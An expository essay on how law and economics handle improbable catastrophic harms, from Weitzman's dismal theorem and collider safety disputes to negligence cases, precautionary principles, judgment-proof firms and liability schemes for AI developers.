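Weitzman's theorem, which he called "dismal", combines this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor. In a common version, its value is 1/C², where C is a person's consumption as a share of today's level. An extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99%. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit. Weitzman shows that it rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, so the average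 value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more for a ruined world.

To keep the numbers finite, he sets a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. If they value avoiding it at 100 times a year's consumption per person, about the usual value for an individual life, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. In the formal theorem, as this valuation grows without limit, so does the amount people should sacrifice today. The theorem requires that the data are finite, that nothing known in advance rules out very large spreads, and that people remain averse to risk however poor they become.

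Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Pindyck objects to the assumption that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable as consumption falls to zero. Zero consumption usually means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some point, its average is finite even with a fat tail. A thin tail can then sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat one.

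Pindyck's formulas can be used to test both sides of this dispute. In his simplified model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C of warming reduces it by 91%. The table gives the average value of an extra dollar, relative to its value without warming, for the two distributions above. These figures are new calculations from his model.

| The value of a dollar stops rising once consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
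|---|---|---|
| 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 91% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinity, and in the first row the thin tail does give the higher figure. But raising the limit from 91% to 99% makes the answer about five times larger with a fat tail, while hardly changing it with a thin one. Weitzman had anticipated this in his original article, where he wrote that anyone can remove the infinity sign, but the result then depends on a cutoff that nobody really understands. Weitzman (2011) added that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to how he had worked them out.

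Weitzman's point seems the more important one for a court. A judge would never order a defendant to spend an infinite amount, so losing the literal theorem matters little. But if nobody can credibly put a ceiling on a harm, the choice of ceiling determines the formula's result.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A forecaster can have the wrong curve, and a physicist can have the wrong argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, they really give the risk *if their argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

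$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. With Posner's $500 trillion loss, this raises the expected loss from $500,000 to $500 million.

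The correction matters only when the stated risk is very low. An extra one in a million makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, or to the risk of an ordinary house fire. Uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can't fall by much.

Known error rates suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable estimate. A study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Experts can also calculate correctly from an incomplete model. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because their model had ignored reactions in one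 form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.

Collider safety arguments have contained errors too. Physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, so similar collisions in a machine must be safe. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so people would see a surviving Earth even if most planets were destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuringly low, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on a complicated model of how planets form.

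Mangano never published a probability for the black-hole disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. At that probability, the expected cost of even a $3.87 septillion loss would be practically nothing. But hardly anyone could be confident that an argument's chance of being wrong was anywhere near that low.

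The weak point in this method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest part to estimate. Their worked example assumes a value of one in a thousand, and the answer is proportional to this value. A flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe doesn't make dropping it dangerous. Ord and colleagues address this case by arguing that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This works only if the loss is finite, since two infinite expected losses don't cancel. Someone also has to judge whether a danger has a plausible mechanism, which the formula doesn't determine.

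A second, independent argument makes an undetected error much less likely to matter. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, the total risk would drop back to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano did something like this for the LHC, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues thought these layers made the case much stronger, but they still wanted further analysis before anyone relied on it alone.

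In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that people who dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI should estimate how likely they are to be wrong, and consider whether they are certain enough for a risk that large. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Even a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. AI researchers have no track record like aviation's to show that the risk is that low.

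### Letting courts examine the experts

A judge can't check the physics, and Johnson shows that the usual American rules for screening expert evidence don't help much. Under those rules, the judge considers whether a theory is testable, but the only way to confirm the critics' theory is to destroy the Earth. The judge also considers whether other scientists generally accept the theory, but those scientists' careers may depend on the experiment.

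Johnson therefore proposes that courts assess how likely the experts are to be wrong. Courts would consider whether the underlying theory is new or still changing, and how many assumptions and calculations the safety argument needs. They would also look for self-interest, groupthink and other innocent failings. Courts are used to questions like these, and they can compel people to testify and hand over documents. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that had damaged the wing.

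He applies this to the colliders. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 new theories suggested that the LHC could. In 2003 the reassurance was that any black holes would evaporate. A leading expert on evaporation questioned that in 2004, and CERN later stopped relying on it. The 2008 argument from dense stars relied on eight white dwarfs, and the data for five of them came from a single paper. The physicist Adrian Kent also found conceptual errors in both of the main papers on strangelets. One of those papers described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

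The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Physicists noticed the weaknesses in their arguments and replaced them with better ones, and evaporation remained the first of Giddings and Mangano's three layers. A court would need a way to distinguish a field that corrects itself from one that keeps inventing reasons to continue. Nearly every specialized field is also close-knit and committed to its own projects, so a court could find evidence of groupthink in almost any of them.

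Johnson's inquiry gives a court evidence about P(not A), which in the formula by Ord and colleagues is the chance that the argument is flawed. It doesn't provide a figure for the danger if the argument is flawed, or a threshold for how much unreliability should stop an experiment. Johnson says his own review looked "unpromising for CERN", but he remains agnostic about whether the LHC should have stopped. His method seems more useful for deciding whether a safety claim needs an independent check than for deciding the case.

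### The wrong rule, or the wrong numbers?

Multiplying probability by loss may be the right rule for such harms, and these failures may occur because nobody knows what numbers to put into it. Or it may be the wrong rule, in which case it would fail even with perfect numbers.

Asteroids are good evidence for the first explanation. A large asteroid and a strangelet would both kill everyone, and Posner gives them the same $600 trillion loss. Yet the formula is useful for deciding what to do about asteroids and almost useless for strangelets. The size of the loss can't explain that difference, but scientists can measure how often asteroids hit, whereas they have never seen a strangelet.

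But the rule itself fails when the possible loss has no limit, so more accurate numbers can't help. The chemical plant's probabilities were known exactly, and its expected loss was still infinite. An infinite L also gives an infinite expected loss, even when P is known to be one in a trillion.

The harder case is a finite loss with a known probability. Suppose a collider were known to have exactly a one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.5 billion people. The expected loss is 6,500 deaths, but people could still dispute whether running the collider would be as bad as an accident certain to kill 6,500. After such an accident, the survivors can compensate families and make changes to prevent another. None of this would be possible after extinction. An insurer could average out the fires at a thousand separate timber yards, but not the risk of extinction, because there is only one Earth. Ord and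 colleagues avoid this dispute by claiming only that the risk is at least as bad as 6,500 deaths.

A defender of the rule can answer that L should be larger if the harm of extinction goes beyond the number of deaths. Weitzman similarly argues that ordinary expected-utility theory can already explain why people fear poorly understood catastrophes so much. This answer is consistent, but it makes the formula less useful. If people choose L by first deciding how much caution they want, they won't learn anything new by multiplying L by P.

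Parson doubts that knowing either number would settle the collider question. The only way to remove the risk is to give up a whole area of research, and people disagree about whether seeking such knowledge is among the noblest things humans do or an indulgence for a small elite. He thinks the calculation is useful because it makes people ask what the research is worth and who bears the danger, but he expects them to choose on other grounds and produce the numbers afterwards.

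For a finite harm, the main problem is usually poor estimates of P and L, and it makes sense to pay for better ones, whether from telescopes or from a second team of physicists. If the harm is unbounded, any expected loss will still depend on an arbitrary ceiling, however much research is done. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure that never appeared in the training examples may face both problems. A judge asked to stop a machine next week can't wait for the research in either case, and needs a rule that works without a reliable P or L. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others have tried to supply one.

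## What rules does the law use for severe or irreversible harm?

Courts dealt with improbable harms long before they heard lawsuits over particle colliders. On August 9, 1947, a batsman at the Cheetham cricket ground in northern England hit a ball that struck Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch and traveled just under 100 yards. Two men who had belonged to the club for over 30 years said such a hit was exceptional for that ground. Stone sued, arguing that a single earlier ball in the road would have been enough warning.

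In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the cricket club had not been negligent. Lord Porter, one of the five judges, estimated that about six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years. He wrote that a remote possibility of injury was not enough and that "there must be sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it", because otherwise nobody could drive a car.

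The Hand formula would probably have given the same result. Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years. If one in a hundred of those balls hit somebody (an invented figure), the club could expect an injury about once in 630 years. The formula would then require the club to spend at most 1/630 of the cost of an injury on prevention each year, which would be too little to pay for much fencing.

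Lord Reid agreed with the result but reasoned differently from Hand. *Cricket in the Dock*, a Daily Star article about the case, summarizes his view that an accident was foreseeable but improbable, and that the law should follow what guides ordinary careful people. Reid considered how likely an injury was and how serious it would be, but not how hard it would be to prevent (Hand's B). In his view, if the game created a substantial risk, the club should not play there at all, however hard prevention was.

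English courts still follow the decision. The High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020 after a lower court had tried to distinguish it, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright in *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021). The lower court had awarded the injured claimant £16,911.84, according to the judgment published by the National Archives.

Fifteen years after the cricket case, Reid considered a small risk of much more serious harm. The engineers of the *Wagon Mound*, a freighter taking on fuel in Sydney, had carelessly let a large quantity of oil overflow into the harbor. The oil drifted around two ships under repair, and welding sparks set it alight. The trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought the oil very difficult, but not impossible, to ignite on water.

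The ships' owners appealed to the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* (1966), usually called *Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, Reid wrote that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The company that had chartered the freighter lost because it had no such reason.

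Keeping the oil out of the harbor would have cost almost nothing and would have saved the ship's fuel. With B so close to zero, the spill fails the Hand test however small P is. The case therefore establishes that a low probability of harm does not by itself excuse a failure to prevent it, but it gives little guidance on how much anyone must spend to prevent an improbable disaster.

Together, Reid's two opinions seem to divide risks by size. People may ignore a far-fetched risk, must weigh a small but real one against the cost of removing it, and must avoid a substantial one even if that means giving up the activity. Reid gave no figures for the boundaries. The lowest boundary is a problem for catastrophes, because people can easily dismiss a one-in-a-million event as far-fetched even when its expected loss is larger than that of many risks they take seriously.

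### Precautions that cost more than they save

English law has a stricter test for some dangers at work. A Mr. Edwards was killed when a section of underground roadway collapsed in a coal mine. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which replied that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's training slides, *Reasonably Practicable*. A 1911 statute required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, according to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable".

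In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to put the risk on one scale and the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner was excused only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. In Hand's terms, the owner may omit a precaution only if

$$B > kPL,$$

where k is some number well above 1. With k equal to 1, this is the Hand formula. If k is 3, the owner has to spend up to $3 to prevent $1 of expected loss.

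The burden of proof matters as much as the multiplier. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant took too little care, so the plaintiff may well lose if nobody can estimate P. Under the mining statute, the owner had to prove the disproportion, so the owner would lose in the same situation. When nobody understands a danger, the burden of proof could decide the case whatever value the court gave to k.

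Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, long applied the same test to the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim from before that Act. In 2011 a UK Supreme Court judge called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test with one of what is "proportionate". Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same wording. The change would presumably bring k much closer to 1.

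The UK government hasn't gone that far. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. It complains that regulators aim to keep the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources, and it says this leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. But it is also keeping the standard assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no safe minimum. On that assumption, a tiny reduction in dose has a tiny benefit, and someone still has to decide how much to pay for it.

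The reforms are running late. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that a think tank had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days overdue.

### Paying to wait

A multiplier is still of little use when P is unknown. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes one rule for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Under its Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and people pay for it because they may know more by then. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning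 to developing land that could not be restored afterwards.

Suppose a company could earn $30 million by pumping waste brine into rock beneath a town's water supply. There is a 20% chance that the rock is cracked, in which case the brine would permanently ruin the water, a loss of $100 million. A test would show for certain whether the rock is cracked, but the year-long delay would reduce the project's earnings to $27 million.

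| Choice | Rock is sound (80%) | Rock is cracked (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | +$30 million | −$70 million | +$10 million |
| Never start | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | +$27 million | $0 | +$21.6 million |

Waiting is worth $11.6 million more than starting now, because the company can then abandon the project if the rock turns out to be cracked. Someone who compared only the first two rows would start now.

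This depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose instead that the company could start now, notice any damage after a year, stop, and clean up for $5 million. If it earned $3 million in that first year, its loss with cracked rock would be $2 million. Starting now would then be worth $23.6 million on average, which is better than waiting.

The case for waiting also depends on what the company learns from the year of testing. If it learned nothing, it would lose $3 million and face the same risk. With these figures, waiting is the better choice if the test would detect more than about a fifth of cracked sites.

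This is consistent with the Hand formula. If the precaution is never starting, its burden is the $30 million in lost earnings, which is more than the expected loss of $20 million, so the company may go ahead. If the precaution is a year's test, its burden averages only $8.4 million, counting the cost of delay if the rock is sound and the lost earnings if it is cracked. Starting without the test is therefore negligent. Option value is a reason to count waiting as a precaution, which a court could easily miss if it compared only starting with never starting.

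Courts can already delay action by issuing a temporary injunction, and Sunstein applies his principle to injunctions in environmental cases. A judge who halts a project for a year gives up some of its benefits but may be able to decide with better evidence, which makes sense if someone will collect that evidence during the year.

Every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) separates two meanings of the word. The first concerns option value, as in the brine example. The second concerns losses that nothing else can make up for, because they are unique or different in kind. A town could pay to pipe in water from elsewhere, but no payment replaces an extinct species. Sunstein thinks the two meanings suit different problems. For the second kind of loss, people would dispute the table's $100 million figure itself, and waiting for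 more evidence about the rock wouldn't settle the dispute.

### How much extra caution for a catastrophe?

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst cases. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) describes several increasingly stringent versions of it.

Under the mildest version, regulators should count a catastrophe at its full expected value, however unlikely it is. In Sunstein's figures, a one-in-a-million risk to 200 million people amounts to 200 expected deaths, worth $1.2 billion at $6 million each. This is just PL, but he thinks it is worth insisting on for two reasons, which he also gives in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and politicians tend to delay when they would have to pay for precautions now but the benefits would come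 long after they leave office.

As with the timber yards, the average number of deaths is the same whether the risks are independent or linked. Independent risks will almost certainly kill around 200 people, while linked risks have a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 200 million.

A stronger version adds a premium for the linked case, so regulators would spend more than $1.2 billion to prevent it. One reason for the premium is that a disaster on that scale destroys the institutions and people that would help with recovery, which causes further damage. Another is that people often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a very large loss, as they do when they buy insurance.

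The argument from further damage doesn't depend on what people prefer. But that damage belongs in L, so a regulator who included it there and then added a premium would count it twice.

The strictest version applies when nobody can assign probabilities. Following the economist Frank Knight, Sunstein and Farber call this "uncertainty" and use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, regulators could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. A defender can answer that people know roughly how dangerous streets are, so maximin doesn't apply there. But even without any probabilities, it seems strange to give up an enormous benefit just to make the worst outcome slightly less bad.

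Farber's proposal, which he calls the α-precautionary principle, deals with that objection by including the best case too. The decision-maker takes the worst and best plausible estimates of harm and gives them weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{harm to plan for} = \alpha \times \text{worst} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{best}.$$

In Farber's example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. The harm to plan for is a weighted average of the two predictions, where α is the weight on the higher one. It is $5.5 billion when α is 0.5, $9.1 billion when α is 0.9, and $10 billion when α is 1. If preventing the harm costs $6 billion, prevention is worthwhile once α is above about 0.56.

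Farber likes that officials would have to choose α openly, because it expresses how pessimistic they are in a way that politicians and the public can understand. He finds that the method supports strong precautions against climate change but weaker ones against nanotechnology. The drawback is that somebody must decide which worst case is "plausible enough to be worth considering", which was the whole dispute over strangelets at Brookhaven.

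### Dangerous precautions

Sunstein also criticizes the broader precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a possible danger. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking any risk would often forbid both the activity and the precaution. He thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance mainly because people focus on one danger and neglect its probability. Farber reports the opposite argument, that the principle helps correct people's mistakes about probability.

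Some precautions create irreversible dangers of their own. Part of the British government's case for looser nuclear rules is that excessive caution about radiation delays low-carbon power stations, and that the environment will suffer "irreversible damage" if climate change continues. Banning a genetically modified crop could prevent lasting harm to wild plants, but children who go hungry without the crop may never recover.

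Waiting is therefore not always the safe choice. In the brine example, the year's delay cost $3 million. If it cost more than $17.5 million, perhaps because a treatment plant elsewhere would fail in the meantime, starting at once would be better on average. Under Sunstein's principles, a regulator should spend something extra on caution but still has to compare the dangers on both sides. If both dangers are irreversible and neither has a known probability, the principles don't determine which one to prevent.

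### Safety beyond the point where it pays

Some American statutes require more than a modest premium. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, limits on toxic substances must protect workers "to the extent feasible". In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court held that the regulator must first find a significant risk. In the leading opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The next year, in a case about cotton dust, the court held that "feasible" means capable of being done, so the regulator doesn't have to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

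Keating defends the Hand formula for businesses that impose ordinary risks, but he thinks such statutes are right about more serious ones. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he defends two standards. A safe-level standard requires people to reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, even if they have to stop the activity. A feasibility standard requires them to reduce a significant risk as far as they can without destroying the activity.

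Keating argues that compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is death, because it can't give a worker his life back. He also thinks it matters who bears the risk. Like Atiq, he objects to adding up small savings for many people until they outweigh the lives of a few. The feasibility standard doesn't require precautions that would close the industry, because the burden on other people would then no longer be small. Workers would lose their livelihoods, and customers would lose something they may need.

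Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner reply in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that the point at which this standard stops requiring precautions has little to do with safety. A profitable industry must spend huge sums for a small benefit, while a struggling one may leave out a precaution that would save many lives because paying for it would close factories. They accept that closures and lost jobs are real harms but argue that cost-benefit analysis can count them along with everything else.

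Their objection to the point where feasibility stops is convincing, but it is less convincing against going beyond the point where costs equal benefits. Keating complains that adding up small savings hides what happens to the few, and counting lost jobs more carefully doesn't answer that. One could accept his fairness argument and still set a different stopping point, for example with a multiplier like the one in *Edwards*.

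### One tank of ammonia

Suppose a fertilizer works has a tank of ammonia beside a village. The best estimate is a 1-in-10,000 chance, over the life of the works, of a leak that kills all 1,000 villagers. At Sunstein's figure of $6 million per life, the loss would be $6 billion and the expected loss $600,000. A $1.5 million containment building would remove the risk. The owner expects to earn $20 million, and other fertilizer works are in the same position. The best estimate isn't very secure, because one study puts the chance at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000.

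| Rule | Most the owner must spend | Is the $1.5 million building required? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | $600,000 | No |
| Catastrophe premium that doubles the loss | $1.2 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, with k = 3 | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Best and worst studies, with α = 0.5 | About $3 million | Yes |
| Worst study only, with α = 1 | $6 million | Yes |
| Feasibility | Just under $20 million | Yes |
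| Safe level | No limit if the risk is significant | Only if 1 in 10,000 is significant |
| Maximin | Up to $6 billion | Yes |

The multipliers and the values of α are invented, and changing them would move the middle rows up or down. Lord Porter's test in the cricket case might require nothing, since a reasonable person would hardly expect a leak at those odds. Reid's later opinion would probably require the owner to weigh the building's cost, because the danger is real and the consequences are terrible.

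The feasibility row illustrates Masur and Eric Posner's complaint. The owner would have to pay for a $19 million precaution that would prevent only a tenth of an expected death, or $190 million per life saved. If each fertilizer plant's expected earnings were only $1 million, no owner would have to put up the $1.5 million building, even though the tank and the village were the same.

Now suppose the danger comes from a possible flaw in the tank's steel. The chance of a flaw is 1%, and a flawed tank has a 1% chance of leaking. Testing the steel before anyone fills the tank would cost $300,000, including the delay. If the owner tests first and puts up the building only if there is a flaw, the average cost is $315,000. That is less than the $600,000 expected loss, so even the Hand formula requires the test.

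The test also removes most of the disagreement in the table. If the steel is flawed, the expected loss rises to $60 million, and the building is worth its price under both the Hand formula and the stricter rules. If the steel is sound, there is nothing to guard against. When such a test is available, requiring it matters more than choosing the right multiplier.

Most of the rules in the table are unworkable for a harm with no credible upper bound. The Hand formula, the premium, the multiplier and Farber's weights all need a figure for L, and maximin sets no upper limit on precaution. Only the feasibility and safe-level standards that Keating defends avoid the problem, because a regulator can apply them without pricing the loss. But the only precaution against a collider disaster was to leave the collider off. A feasibility standard would have allowed it to run, since that standard doesn't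 require anyone to give up an activity, and a safe-level standard would have depended on a probability that the physicists couldn't agree on.

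## Can liability work when the harm is too large for anyone to pay?

If the fertilizer works' ammonia killed all 1,000 villagers, the loss would be $6 billion at Sunstein's figure. An owner worth $50 million could pay less than 1% of that. Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof, meaning its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it can cause. The threat of a lawsuit gives such an owner too little reason to be careful, even if a court measures P and L accurately.

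Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who could face a $100,000 judgment. He can lose only what he has, so he acts as if the harm were $30,000. In symbols, an injurer with assets y who is strictly liable minimizes

$$x + p(x)\min(L, y).$$

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion makes a product that could do $1 trillion of damage. It acts as if L were $1 billion. The table compares it with a firm worth $100 billion that makes the same product. The last two columns add each firm's safety spending to the damages it can expect to pay under strict liability. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the fact that money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to claim.)

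| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Cost to the $1 billion firm | Cost to the $100 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| $4 million | 0.5% | $5 billion | $9 million | $504 million |
| $8 million | 0.2% | $2 billion | $10 million | $208 million |
| $200 million | 0.02% | $200 million | $200.2 million | $220 million |

Spending $200 million on safety is best for society, because the total of safety spending and expected harm is then lowest, at $400 million. But under strict liability the smaller firm spends only $4 million and the larger one $8 million.

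Negligence can do better than strict liability, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. If the court sets due care at $200 million, the larger firm complies, since its cheapest alternative costs $208 million. The smaller firm doesn't comply, because it can spend $4 million, be negligent, and expect to lose $9 million in all. It would comply only if doing so cost less than $9 million. Shavell proves more generally that injurers with very few assets ignore the standard, but that injurers start to meet it at a level of wealth where strict liability would still produce too little care.

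In this example, if a court required only $8 million of safety spending, the smaller firm would comply, and the chance of disaster would be 0.2%. If the court required the ideal $200 million, the firm would spend $4 million, and the chance would be 0.5%.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses this reasoning to defend negligence for AI. In its example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Its lawyers can also tell its managers that following good safety practice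 offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how limited this advantage is. A developer with $5 billion risks a $200 billion harm and can choose a $10 million, $50 million or $200 million safety program, which would lower the chance of harm to 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%. He says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive programs. But with the $10 million program, it expects to lose at most $60 million, which is the price of the program plus a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it might spend $50 million to escape liability, but not $200 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also find that in more realistic models negligence can produce less care than strict liability.

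### Making the firm insure

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000 in assets, bought $100,000 of coverage, 70 percent of his premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay.

The law could require firms to insure against the full harm. If the insurer can see how careful a firm is, the premium gives the firm an incentive to be careful that the threat of a lawsuit couldn't. In the table, a fair premium for the full $1 trillion would fall from $5 billion to $200 million as safety spending rose from $4 million to $200 million. A firm that could pay the premium would choose the safest option. It would give up the business if it couldn't earn enough to cover the premium and the safety spending.

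If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory insurance reduces a firm's incentive to take it. The premium is the same whatever the firm does, and the firm's own assets are no longer at risk. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't check inspections or staff training, the utility may skimp on them, whereas without insurance it would have its own $200 million to protect. An insurer of AI developers would probably have the same difficulty. It could confirm that a developer had run a safety test more easily than it could confirm that anyone had taken the result seriously.

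The law could instead require firms to have enough assets to pay for an accident, but this can exclude useful businesses. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who would gladly have paid the $100,000. The law could also make parent companies liable, threaten managers with prison, or regulate safety directly.

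### Damages for losses that money can't repair

Even if the defendant can pay, the court still has to choose an amount. Damages normally aim to leave the victim no worse off, but no payment does that for parents who have lost a child. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, proposes running the Hand formula backwards. The court finds a precaution that most people agree is reasonable and only just worth its cost, and solves for the loss:

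$$L = \frac{B}{p}.$$

Here p is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to reduce the chance of a death by 1 in 10,000, damages for a death should be $1 million. Similarly, if a worker would pay $15,000 to avoid an extra one-percentage-point chance of dying from cancer, damages for his death would be $1.5 million, even though no sum would make him accept certain death.

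In a negligence case the court has to decide what care was reasonable, so it should already have much of the evidence for B and p. Cooter thinks awards would rise. In 28 car accident cases where plaintiffs won wrongful death claims, the median award was about $927,000, while a survey of what people pay for safety put the value of preventing a death at $2 million to $7 million.

Cooter's argument could be circular, because courts use L to decide which precautions are reasonable, and he uses reasonable precautions to find L. He avoids this by starting from everyday dangers, for which people have already settled on a sensible amount of care. Ayal (2003), in *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, sees value in the argument but has misgivings about its method.

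The proposal is less useful for catastrophes. People have no settled custom about how much to spend on avoiding human extinction. Cooter remarks that the risk of a war destroying humanity "may not be worth any amount of money", but that such a risk doesn't lead to tort suits. Larger awards also don't help if the defendant can't pay them. At $1.5 million per death, damages for a million deaths would be $1.5 trillion.

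### Weil's proposal for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, has designed a liability scheme for harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes two weaknesses in current American law, one of which is that victims must prove negligence. That is very hard when nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, and Weil says that not building or releasing the system doesn't count as a precaution.

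The other weakness is that victims can't always collect. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the company or stop the courts from working. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. Making developers pay for every harm they can compensate would therefore leave most of the expected harm uncovered.

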